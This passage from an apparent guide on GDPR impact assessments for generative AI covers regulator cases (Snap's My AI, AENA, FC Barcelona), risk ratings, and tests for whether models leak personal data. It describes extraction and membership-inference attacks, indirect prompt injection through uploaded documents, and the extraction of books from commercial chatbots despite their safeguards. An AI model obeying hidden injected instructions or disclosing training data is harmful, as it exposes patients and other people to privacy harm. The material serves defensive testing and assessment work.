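In 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance on how the GDPR applies to generative AI, with a checklist for organisations that buy or use it. According to Digital Government's *Working with generative AI* (2026), a key question in the checklist is whether the application can work without personal data. GRC Report's *Dutch Privacy Regulator Draws GDPR Guardrails for Generative AI* adds that the checklist covers whether organisations want to use generative AI, whether they can, and whether the law allows it. The regulator wants organisations to ask these questions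 early, while the project is still taking shape and changes are easy to make. It describes the guidance as its initial interpretation of the GDPR, so the details may change.

Asking early can change a design considerably. The clinic's chatbot needs no personal data to explain opening hours or how to prepare for a blood test. The clinic needs the patient's identity to book an appointment, but the model may not need it. The patient could tell the chatbot which kind of appointment they want, and the chatbot could then open an ordinary form that sends the name and date of birth straight to the calendar. The developer would receive those details only if the patient typed them into the chat. If the clinic rejects this design because patients find it tiresome to switch between a chat and a form, it should record that reason and any evidence for it.

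Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, has punished two organisations whose DPIAs were weak on this point, though neither case involved generative AI. According to CMS, the AEPD fined the airport operator AENA €10,043,002 because its DPIA for facial recognition did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. The AEPD also suspended the system until AENA carried out a proper DPIA.

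In 2023, the football club FC Barcelona asked its roughly 143,000 members to update their records. Members who did so online had to take a selfie, which software compared with the photo on their identity document. In March 2026 the AEPD fined the club €500,000 over its DPIA, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The AEPD considered the club's reasoning circular because it had treated the face comparison as settled before asking whether it was proportionate. An alternative existed, since some members had verified their identity in person at the club's offices.

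The same mistake is easy to make with a chatbot. "The chatbot needs the conversation history to remember the conversation" is true but doesn't justify keeping the history. The clinic would have to explain why patients benefit from a chatbot that remembers, and why the chatbot needs 90 days of history when most bookings take a few minutes. If the real reason is to investigate complaints, the clinic could check how soon after an appointment patients usually complain and keep the conversations for that long.

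The EDPB's scraping guidelines suggest considering whether synthetic data (artificially generated examples) could replace real people's data in training. A developer that still needs real data can define precisely what it will collect and avoid websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data or that clearly object to scraping. After collection, it can filter out personal details or replace them.

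This part of the DPIA must also name a legal basis for each purpose. Developers that scrape the web often rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to have such an interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Special category data needs a further justification under Article 9. DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Article 9 also covers sensitive data that users type into chatbots without being asked. The clinic must therefore address Article 9 even though its chatbot never asks for a diagnosis.

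In its earlier DPIAs, Snap had compared My AI with an ordinary search engine. The ICO wanted to know how the two differed, since people might tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box. Snap addressed this in the fifth DPIA and concluded that users would, if anything, be more tentative with My AI. It also named its legal bases, including, for special category data, explicit consent or, alternatively, substantial public interest.

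### Rating the risks

The EDPB's template distinguishes between harm from a system that works as planned and harm from a fault, accident or attack. For example, if the clinic's managers can read what patients say about the receptionists, patients may be harmed as a result even though the system is working as planned. A DPIA writer with a background in security may overlook this kind of harm by thinking mainly of attacks.

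Snap identified seven risks to users in general:

- My AI may give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers.
- Users may share special category data or data about criminal offences, which would make a leak or misuse more harmful.
- Someone may gain access to conversations, or use them, without authorisation.
- Users aged 13 to 17 may overshare, or rely on My AI so much that they become isolated or lonely.
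- Users who don't pay for Snapchat+ cannot remove My AI from the top of their chat list, and may assume that it uses their data even if they ignore it.
- A user's approximate location, combined with what they write, may help to identify them and expose them to physical harm.
- My AI may process data about people who never chose to interact with it.

Snap then went through the risks to teenagers separately, using the 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing online services for children.

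To rate each risk, Snap used a matrix from the ICO's guidance. The writer finds the overall level where likelihood and severity meet.

| Severity | Remote | Reasonable possibility | More likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Low | High | High |
| Some impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Minimal impact | Low | Low | Low |

Snap used slightly different words, such as "probable" for likelihood and "significant" for severity. The ICO's decision contains the full rating for only one of the seven general risks (the sharing of sensitive data) and three of the risks to teenagers.

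| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Initial level | Residual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users share special category or criminal offence data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
| Teenagers see unsuitable content, including advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

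These ratings are inconsistent. Snap rated a "probable" and "significant" harm as a high risk for teenagers but a medium risk for sensitive data. The matrix rates a probable harm as high whether "significant" means some impact or serious harm, so the rating for sensitive data looks one level too low. The rating for profiling is more cautious than the matrix, which rates every remote harm as low. Snap may have had reasons for departing from the matrix, but the decision does not mention any, and the ICO did not comment on the difference.

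One weakness of the matrix is that it rates any remote harm as low risk, however severe. The EDPB warns in its template that severity alone may make a risk unacceptable, even if the harm is unlikely. If a patient's violent partner learned of her appointment from the chatbot, she could be in serious danger, and the clinic should not dismiss that risk just because it will rarely happen.

"Remote" is also ambiguous when a system has many users. Suppose the chatbot gives an appointment to the wrong person once in every 100,000 conversations. For any one patient the chance is tiny. The clinic expects 500,000 conversations a month:

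500,000 × 1/100,000 = 5 wrong disclosures a month

The clinic should therefore record both the patient's own chance of harm, to judge what the system means for her, and the monthly total, to judge whether the clinic can accept it. For some harms, such as a model repeating its training data, the rate has to come from tests.

FC Barcelona's DPIA shows why uniformly low risk ratings deserve scrutiny. The club sorted its risks into 17 categories, rated 14 low and three negligible, and concluded that the system presented no significant risk. The AEPD found that the ratings gave too little weight to the sensitivity of biometric data. The club had listed "image (photograph)" among the data it used, but not facial biometric data. Because it left out the most sensitive data, it was poorly placed to rate the risks to that data. A clinic that described health data as "booking enquiries" would have the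 same problem.

Some assessors convert levels of likelihood and severity into numbers and average them, which can hide one severe risk among many mild ones. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, with no numerical scores or averaging across rights. The GDPR does not require this method for a DPIA, but avoiding averages is sensible there too.

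### From initial to residual risk

Snap's assessment of unsuitable content for teenagers shows how a protective measure is supposed to change a risk rating. Snap first considered My AI without any protection, where teenagers could see content, including advertisements, that might harm their safety and wellbeing. It judged this probable and significant, and the overall risk high.

Snap then set out its measures. It puts each user in an age group based on the age the user has declared or the age Snap infers, whichever is lower. A fifteen-year-old who claims to be twenty still counts as a teenager if Snap infers their age correctly. With each request, Snap sends OpenAI the age group and an instruction to give age-appropriate answers on subjects such as alcohol. Parents can see in Snapchat's "Family Centre" whether their child is using My AI. With these measures in place, Snap rated the residual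 risk as medium.

The published decision does not say whether Snap thought it had reduced the likelihood, the severity or both. The age instruction probably affects likelihood, because an unsuitable answer that gets through is no less harmful. On the ICO's matrix, a harm with "some impact" would fall from high to medium risk if its likelihood fell from "more likely than not" to "reasonable possibility", which fits Snap's result. The EDPB's template has separate columns for residual likelihood and residual severity, so readers don't have to guess which one changed.

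A description of the age instruction does not show how well it works. A red team could test this by sending the same requests from accounts with different ages and comparing how often unsuitable content gets through. If the rates were nearly equal, the instruction would not justify a lower rating, however carefully Snap had described it.

Earlier versions of Snap's DPIA show other ways this part can fail. Snap claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of someone tracking conversations, but did not explain what the policies were. In the fifth DPIA, it described restrictions on access, users' ability to delete their data, and a rule that kept certain sensitive topics out of long-term storage. It also recorded which alternatives it had rejected and why, which it had not done in any earlier version.

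Snap also moved a warning to users without updating the DPIA. The first three versions relied on a notice that told new users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap removed this warning from the notice and left it on a support page, despite evidence that people were sharing such information. A revised notice reached iPhones on 18 December 2023 and Android phones four days later, almost a month after the date of the fifth DPIA. Article 35(7) allows a DPIA to include planned measures, but these don't protect people until they are carried out, so the EDPB's template has tick boxes for whether each measure is planned, partly in place or complete.

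All four early versions of Snap's assessment rated the residual risk to teenagers as high and marked it "accepted". A high residual risk requires prior consultation with the regulator, and Snap had not consulted. Snap explained that its staff had agreed on "medium" at meetings in February 2023, but that someone had recorded this wrongly and staff had copied the mistake into three further versions without noticing. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The ICO noted inconsistencies in the details but accepted the explanation and found no breach of the duty to consult.

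Tying each measure to a particular risk can help the clinic avoid mistakes in its ratings. A code sent to the patient's phone makes it harder for a neighbour to obtain her appointment details. A shorter retention period limits what a thief can take, so it also reduces severity. Neither measure prevents the model from inventing a doctor's advice, so the clinic needs a different one for that risk, such as restricting the chatbot to approved text on medical matters. The clinic should then show the result to its data protection officer and, where appropriate, to some patients. The EDPB's template has a field for the patients' views, and for the controller's reasons if it did not ask for them. Patients are likely to think of harms that the IT staff have missed, especially harms from people they live with.

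### What the ICO accepted

The ICO decided that the fifth DPIA met the requirements of Article 35 as of 22 November 2023, and closed the case without an order. It assessed whether Snap had considered the right questions in enough detail, and stated that it did not endorse the answers. It did not find that My AI was safe or lawful. It made no finding on whether users are more tentative with a chatbot, whether they expect advertisements based on their conversations, or whether Snap may lawfully keep the data for as long as it does. It did not examine whether Snap's legal bases were valid. It also made no final ruling on the DPIA that Snap had at launch, although My AI had been running for almost nine months by November.

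This arguably rewards paperwork. A company can launch with a thin assessment, wait for the regulator to object, and then have its lawyers write a more detailed one. If the new version covers every point in the guidance, the company passes, even if some of its conclusions are wishful, and the product has stayed on the market throughout. Snap's inconsistent ratings passed without comment, which gives this criticism some support.

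The ICO's demand for detail is defensible because a judgement has to be written down before anyone can challenge it. A table cell that says only "probable" gives no reasoning to dispute, whereas Snap's claim that people would be cautious with My AI could be checked against Snap's own records. The ICO had already cited an internal Snap log of problem responses when it provisionally found that My AI was processing data about users' ethnicity and sexual orientation. The demand for detail also had effects beyond the document, as Snap rewrote the notice that users see and parents gained the ability to switch My AI off on their child's account.

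The courts take a similar view of how far a DPIA's conclusions are open to review. In a 2019 case about police use of facial recognition in South Wales, the High Court held that a controller must exercise reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry, and fails to do so if its approach is "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking". The High Court accepted the police force's DPIA, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found it deficient because the force had written it on the mistaken basis that the system did not infringe people's right to privacy. The claimant could challenge that basis because the force had put its reasoning in writing.

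The defence is persuasive only if someone tests what the controller has written. In Snap's case, the ICO did not test a reasoned claim about users' behaviour. The AEPD was more willing to question FC Barcelona's ratings themselves, so a controller with users in several countries should not count on every regulator being as restrained as the ICO. The clinic can prepare for a sceptical reader by writing next to each rating the evidence for it and the result that would change it. "Remote, because we think patients are honest" would fail as soon as a regulator questioned it. The clinic could instead write "Remote, because testers who knew a patient's name and date of birth could not obtain her appointment without the code sent to her phone", which the regulator can check.

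## Testing whether a model reveals personal data

The clinic's DPIA also has to cover people who have never been its patients. The model behind the chatbot was trained on text about millions of people, and it might repeat some of that text in a conversation about a blood test. Usually only the developer can test for this properly, but the clinic has to understand the results well enough to rate the risk.

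### Why a model can hold personal data

Training gradually adjusts a language model's parameters so that it predicts each passage in the training documents better. The model does not keep the documents as files. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar or facts that many documents repeat. But the sentence around a phone number gives little clue to its digits, so the model can predict the number well only by memorising it.

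*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed that even a tiny model can reveal personal data from its training text. The researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on it. The model was too small to store the articles word for word, but when the researchers typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it supplied the rest. Memorisation began early in training, so stopping sooner did not prevent it. Models are now much larger, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that later research found that larger models memorise more and that repetition in the training data makes text easier to extract.

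In September 2024 the Irish data protection regulator asked the EDPB whether a finished model always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that it does not. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though these are only numbers. Some models cannot be anonymous, such as one adapted to imitate a particular person's voice. Regulators must decide case by case whether other models are anonymous.

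### When a developer may call a model anonymous

A developer has to show that somebody is very unlikely to obtain personal data about people in the training data, either by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB wants both likelihoods to be "insignificant" for any person in the training data, so a low average likelihood is not enough if the model reliably gives out a few people's phone numbers.

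The developer must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost, time, available technology and what else an attacker may know. A model that anyone can download needs more resistance to attack than one that only a company's employees can access. Regulators should also consider direct access to the model, so a filter that blocks phone numbers in a chatbot's replies does not by itself show that the model is safe from extraction.

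The EDPB names several kinds of attack that developers could test against, including extraction of training text, membership inference, and attempts to reconstruct training data or infer a person's characteristics. A regulator may ask for:

- the DPIA, or the decision that none was necessary
- the data protection officer's advice
- the measures that reduce identification, for each source of training data, and the threats they address
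- an analysis of the model's resistance to attack, including the ratio of training data to parameters
- test reports that state who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
- what the developer told deployers and the people concerned about the remaining risk

If the regulator can't confirm from these documents that the measures work, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

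Whether the model is anonymous also matters to the clinic. If the model still contains personal data, the clinic should check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for example by asking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the operation of the model itself, but it still applies to everything patients type. The clinic gains little from arguing that the model is anonymous, and can assume that it holds some personal data and assess how easily it reveals that data. The opinion is still in use. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, lists it in the glossary as the "AI Opinion".

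### Extraction: can someone draw out the training text?

An extraction test needs access to the training data, because the tester has to know the right answer. It usually goes like this:

1. Choose training documents that contain personal data, such as an email address.
2. Give the model the text that comes just before the address.
3. Let the model continue the text many times, since its replies vary.
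4. Count how many addresses it reproduces exactly.
5. Repeat the test with a control, to find out how many matches would occur without memorisation.

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested Pythia models, whose training data is public, in this way on 500 documents, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. Each model had 32 attempts per document. As a control, Maricato also gave the model unrelated text and excluded any address or number that it produced there too. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked the address or number from 83 of the 500 documents (16.6 per cent), 64 with an email address and 19 with a phone number. Its rate was 35.8 per cent for code and similar files and 12.1 per cent for ordinary prose. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, had an overall rate of 5.6 per cent.

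Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that tests like this overstate the danger. They tested three models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. But nearly all the successes came when the preceding text gave away most of the answer. It might contain the person's name, from which anyone could guess the address, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. When the researchers excluded such cases, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

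This objection applies to part of Maricato's result. The control there rules out addresses that the model produces regardless of the prompt, such as a company's help desk address, but not addresses that it guesses from a name, because the unrelated text doesn't contain the name either. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for an experiment in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), in which GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 different real addresses from 5,000 prompts consisting of blank email headers. All these addresses appeared in its training data. The model might have guessed a few by combining a common name with a company's domain, but the prompts contained no names to work from.

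The disagreement is about memorisation, but a DPIA also has to consider harm. If a stalker gets a woman's address from a chatbot, she is in the same danger whether the model memorised it or guessed it. The tester should therefore report how many answers were correct in total and how many remain correct after the clues are removed. The clinic can use the first number to judge the danger to people, and the developer can use the second to judge whether its model has retained their data.

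A good control uses similar text that the model cannot have seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of a 32-billion-parameter model with 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training data ended. When asked for the next 10 tokens, the model matched 7.54 per cent of the training passages, but the control passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. A control is especially important in tests for personal data because names and email addresses are short. Random digits are harder to guess than the end of a sentence, but an email address made of a first name, a surname and a hospital's domain may be no harder.

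The number of attempts also affects the result. If the model produces a phone number with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a hundred attempts would reveal the number about 1 per cent of the time, and 30,000 attempts about 95 per cent of the time. A program might make that many attempts, though a patient will not. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of it word for word. This gap between what a model has memorised and what an attacker can extract is relevant to the EDPB's test of reasonable means, and gives the clinic a reason to limit how many questions one user can ask.

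A chatbot that refuses to reveal data may still be able to reveal it. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained copyrighted text from four commercial chatbots despite their safeguards (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The amount ranged from part of one chapter to almost a whole book.

### Membership inference: was this record in the training data?

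In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer alone can expose sensitive information. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on letters to its HIV patients, anyone who could show that a man's letter was in the training data would reveal his diagnosis.

1. The tester collects records that were in the training data (members) and similar ones that were not (non-members).
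2. The tester scores each record by how probable the model finds its text. In a stronger version, the tester compares this with the score from a reference model that never saw the record.
3. The tester sets a threshold that flags very few non-members.
4. The tester counts how many members score above it.

Even a low false-positive rate can make most of an attack's matches wrong when few of the candidate records were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training data. If the attack detects 5 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 50 records correctly and 99 wrongly.

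| | Records | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Non-members | 99,000 | 0.1% | 99 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 149 |

Only 50 of the 149 matches are correct, about a third. If the attack wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members, it would produce 990 false matches, and fewer than one match in twenty would be correct.

The attack still poses a privacy risk, because it raises the chance that a person on the list is a member from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3. If the list were presented as one of HIV patients, it could also harm the 99 people wrongly included.

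Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large models, partly because many tests have compared dissimilar texts. They usually measure success by AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On a popular benchmark that compares older Wikipedia articles with newer ones, Maricato reached 0.97 with a program that used only the words in the articles, not the model. The program could tell old articles from new ones, so a high score on that benchmark does not show that a model leaks anything.

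In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed much of this problem by matching texts from the training data with texts outside it on features such as wording, date and quality. They ran 18 attacks on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best attacks averaged an AUC of only 0.68, and the scores stopped improving between 13 and 32 billion parameters. Using unmatched texts changed some attacks' scores by as much as 0.42.

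The attacks may have done poorly because they were weak, rather than because the models were safe. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models, far more than most attackers could afford. On models of up to about a billion parameters, trained under normal conditions, their attack clearly beat guessing (an AUC of 0.5) but stayed below 0.7.

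The most direct evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and added one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The published model, trained on the same data without these additions, served as a nearly perfect reference. The attack tried to identify which documents were in the training data (the "members"). For documents that the model saw once, its AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members, it caught 3.8 per cent of members. If 0.2 per cent of the candidates were members, fewer than one in a hundred of the documents flagged at that threshold would be members. Without a reference model, the attacks performed close to chance.

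So the weakness does not seem to be just a matter of clumsy attacks. A single document usually leaves too faint a trace in a large model for anyone to identify it with confidence. But Banaei and colleagues also found conditions under which detection becomes much easier:

- **Repetition.** When the model saw a document eight times, a similar test caught 79 per cent of members, though with only about 100 pairs this figure is rough.
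- **Short, formulaic text.** With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the attack caught 52 per cent of posts from a question-and-answer website, compared with 5.5 per cent of scientific papers.
- **Groups of documents.** With 13 matched pairs and a close reference model, a tester has an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the developer used a collection.

Appointment letters may resemble those posts more than they resemble scientific papers. Developers also often train on a small dataset several times when they adapt a model to a special purpose. Hayes and colleagues found that the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. A hospital that adapts a model to its own letters therefore cannot rely on reassuring results from models that were trained on most of their text only once.

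A developer cannot use a membership test in place of an extraction test, or the reverse. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues scored as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were in it, but none was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Maricato found the opposite pattern. The models gave out some people's exact addresses, but average membership scores added nothing to what the words alone revealed.

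### Planted test records

Planted records, or "canaries", avoid the problem of finding suitable comparisons because the tester invents them. Carlini and colleagues developed the method:

1. Choose a format, such as "The clinic's reference number is" followed by six digits.
2. Pick the digits at random and put the sentence into the training data. Insert some test records once and others many times.
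3. Train the model exactly as planned for the real one.
4. Have the model score every possible number in that format, and rank them from most to least probable.
5. Calculate the exposure from the rank of the number that was planted.

The formula is:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the planted value)

Six digits allow one million values. If the model ranks the planted number first, the exposure is:

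log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1) = 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits

Each bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. The maximum of 19.9 bits applies only to this format, and a longer number would have a higher maximum. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular task), also notes that exposure depends on the set of candidates. Testers should report the number of possible values along with the result.

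A single planted record can also mislead. A model that has learned nothing about the number will rank it at random, which gives a median exposure of 1, although *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) explains an exposure of zero as no memorisation. One record in eight will reach 3 bits or more by chance, and about one in a thousand will reach 10. A tester who plants 50 records can check whether their scores are higher than chance would produce.

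The method is useful because it can detect memorisation before the model starts to output the secret. Carlini and colleagues used it on Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages. They planted phrases in the training data between one and 10,000 times. Rare phrases showed negligible exposure, and even those planted 10,000 times reached only about 10 bits, too little for the researchers' extraction methods to recover them. The results helped to set limits on how much the model could learn from any small group of users. In other experiments, they trained two models to almost the same accuracy and found that one memorised far more. Developers can therefore use planted records to choose a safer training method as well as to check the finished model.

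Only someone who controls the training can run this test, and they have to plan it before training starts. The clinic therefore can't run it on a model that is already trained, but it can ask the developer for exposure results. If it later fine-tunes a model on its patients' conversations, it can first add some fictitious patients to the training data.

### Leaks that arise in the product

None of these tests covers the clinic's calendar or its stored conversations, so the clinic has to test those itself.

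A fault in the clinic's store of conversations could attach one patient's history to another's session, or an employee could read conversations without a good reason. If the developer also trained a model on the conversations, the model could later reveal them. *Large language models and data protection*, a 2024 explainer from Privacy International, describes this danger for text that users type in. The clinic's contract forbids such training, but the clinic should check that its account settings match the contract.

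**Retrieved documents.** An assistant that searches company records can often read more of them than the person using it. If the engineering firm from the earlier example connected its writing assistant to personnel files, an employee who asked for help with a letter about pay might receive a colleague's salary. This would happen without any malfunction, because somebody gave the assistant access to the file without checking whether the employee was allowed to read it.

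An attacker may hide an instruction in a web page, email or uploaded document that an assistant reads. An assistant that follows the instruction may disclose data from the conversation or from connected records. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The user may have done nothing unusual and may never see the instruction. The clinic's chatbot would become vulnerable to this attack if patients could upload referral letters.

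The clinic can use planted records here as well. Its testers could create two fictitious patients, give one a distinctive diagnosis, and try to obtain it from the other's account. They should search for the diagnosis in the replies, the stored logs, and the data that leaves the clinic's servers, since a leak may not appear on the screen. The same two patients can be used to test for all three kinds of leak.

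The most reliable mitigations limit what the system can reach. If the calendar tool can open only the appointments of the patient who has logged in, a hidden instruction to fetch someone else's will fail, whatever the model does. Telling the model to keep other patients' data private is weaker protection because an attacker may get around that instruction. The DPIA should record which kind of protection the clinic relies on.

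### What a negative result can support in a DPIA

A test that extracts no personal data is evidence only about the attacks the testers tried. The EDPB says this is true even of tests that use the best-known attacks, and Cooper and colleagues add that a model may have memorised a passage even if testers fail to extract it. The result can justify a lower likelihood rating for a particular risk in the DPIA, as long as the rating relies only on what the test measured.

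| Invented result | What the clinic may conclude | What it may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Testers recovered none of 500 email addresses, with 32 attempts each | This method would probably recover fewer than 0.6% of similar addresses | The model contains no personal data |
| Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.51 | These attacks could hardly tell members from non-members on average | No individual's record is detectable |
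| Records planted once had a median exposure of 1 bit | Training leaves little trace of a similar record that appears once | A record that appears 20 times is safe |
| One test patient never obtained the other's diagnosis | The access checks withstood these attempts in this version | The checks will still work after the next update |

A finding that a model reveals no personal data is more convincing if the testers show that their method can extract memorised text. They can include a few passages the model has almost certainly memorised, such as a famous speech. If the method fails to recover even those, its failure to find email addresses is not evidence that the model won't reveal them.

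The language used for testing also matters. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites research on multilingual models in which, among similar languages, those with less training data tended to show more memorisation. A clinic whose patients write in Basque should not rely on a test in Spanish.

The clinic will often have only a sentence from its supplier, such as "testing found no leakage of personal data". Before using it as evidence, the clinic should ask which version the developer tested, how many records and attempts it used, what controls it ran, and whether the testers attacked the model directly or through a filtered chatbot. A developer that has prepared the documents the EDPB describes should be able to answer quickly. If the clinic gets no answers, it can still use the model, but in its DPIA it should treat the likelihood of a leak as unknown and rely on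 measures it controls. For example, the clinic could check replies for phone numbers and addresses that appear in neither the conversation nor its own records, and block them before a patient sees them.

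## Planning a red team

The clinic's DPIA now contains claims that only a test can support, for example that a neighbour who knows a patient's name and date of birth cannot find out about her appointment. Before anyone attacks the chatbot, the clinic has to decide which harms to look for, who will do the testing and what counts as a failure. A team that leaves these decisions until later will be tempted to fit them to the results.

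### Ofcom's description of the process

In July 2024 Ofcom became one of the first regulators to publish a full account of red teaming for generative AI. Its staff interviewed experts, spoke to firms and joined real exercises, and found that most exercises have four stages:

1. Put together a team and set its objectives.
2. Write attacks and run them against the model.
3. Analyse the replies to see which attacks produced harmful output.
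4. Act on the findings and perhaps publish them.

To show how much work red teaming takes, Ofcom estimated the effort for a team of twelve doing it for the first time at a hypothetical large social media service, used mainly by children, that wants to add a chatbot. The team tests whether the chatbot will produce content that promotes eating disorders. An outside specialist helps define such content. The team then invents typical users, including a child who comes across the content by accident and one who is already ill and searches for it. The testers write the first attacks by hand and use a language model to turn them into 10,000 variants.

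| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |
| Total | 143 |

Planning takes 43 of the 143 days, even though the exercise covers a single harm. The estimate leaves out computing costs and the cost of fixing any problems the team finds. The clinic's IT staff could not spare that much time, but Ofcom stresses that one person looking at a handful of harms can still do useful work.

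Ofcom is frank about the limits of the method. Testers cannot reproduce everything real users will do, and a determined attacker may spend hours on a conversation that a test team has no time for. Reviewers miss harmful replies, and video and audio take longer to check than text. Since each exercise uses its own attacks, the results of two exercises are hard to compare. Ofcom suggests ten steps to firms that decide to go ahead:

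- Define the harm clearly, with examples.
- Choose a measure of the results and a threshold for "unsafe".
- Recruit testers with varied backgrounds and expertise.
- Repeat the exercise after every major change.
- Match the team's resources to the risk.
- Record the methods and share the results widely.
- Set aside time and money for fixes.
- Be prepared to cancel the release.
- Use other kinds of evaluation as well.
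- Keep up with research on red teaming.

Ofcom wrote in 2024 that it might later recommend red teaming in its codes of practice. Its more recent work on chatbots is more useful for deciding which harms to test for than how to test for them. Ofcom's *New priority offences* statement (2026) added research on AI chatbots to the suicide and self-harm chapter of its Register of Risks, a collection of evidence on online harms. Its *Artificial Intimacy* (November 2026) brings together research on how people in the UK use AI companions. Ofcom also expects online services to use more internal and external evidence in their risk assessments, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*, and red teaming is an obvious source of such evidence. The child safety rules that Ofcom finalised in November 2026 focus instead on detection. They would require large platforms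 to detect abuse material that users share publicly, from February 2027 if Parliament approves, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

### Which harms, and who might cause them

The clinic can take its list of harms from the DPIA and any other risk assessment it has done, starting with the most severe harms and those whose likelihood it has only guessed. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, recommend giving testers a question for each area, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" A DPIA usually answers the first two parts, but the third is easy to neglect and can change the result. A code sent to the patient's phone may stop a curious neighbour but not a violent partner who can unlock the phone. If the testers only play the neighbour, the clinic will record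 a pass without having tested whether the code stops the partner, who is more dangerous.

Many harms need no attacker at all. Ofcom distinguishes ordinary use, in which harmless questions lead to harmful answers, from deliberate misuse and from attempts to get round a filter. The clinic's list might begin like this:

| Risk in the DPIA | Who might cause it | What testers try | What counts as a failure |
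|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else learns of an appointment | A neighbour, or a partner with access to the phone | Impersonating the patient, with and without her phone | The chatbot reveals or confirms any detail |
| The chatbot invents medical advice | A patient with an ordinary question | Everyday questions about symptoms and medicines | Any advice outside the approved text |
| An emergency goes unnoticed | A patient who describes symptoms vaguely | Misspelled, indirect or non-native descriptions | No handover to a receptionist |
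| An outsider cancels bookings | A prankster or a former employee | Role play and persistent persuasion | Any change to another patient's booking |

A fixed list makes the results easier to score, but testers who keep to it will miss whatever its writer did not foresee. For example, OpenAI's outside testers discovered that the speech version of GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, which few people would have thought to put on a list. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites an interview with an expert who had tested a Chinese government chatbot by checking whether it would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on an official list. A team can complete such a test and still overlook every harm that has no keyword. The clinic could have testers spend most of their time on the list and the rest exploring freely.

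The patients' views in the DPIA can suggest further tests. Ren and colleagues found that few red teamers used research on actual users, and that red teamers gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were protecting.

### Which version, and how much access

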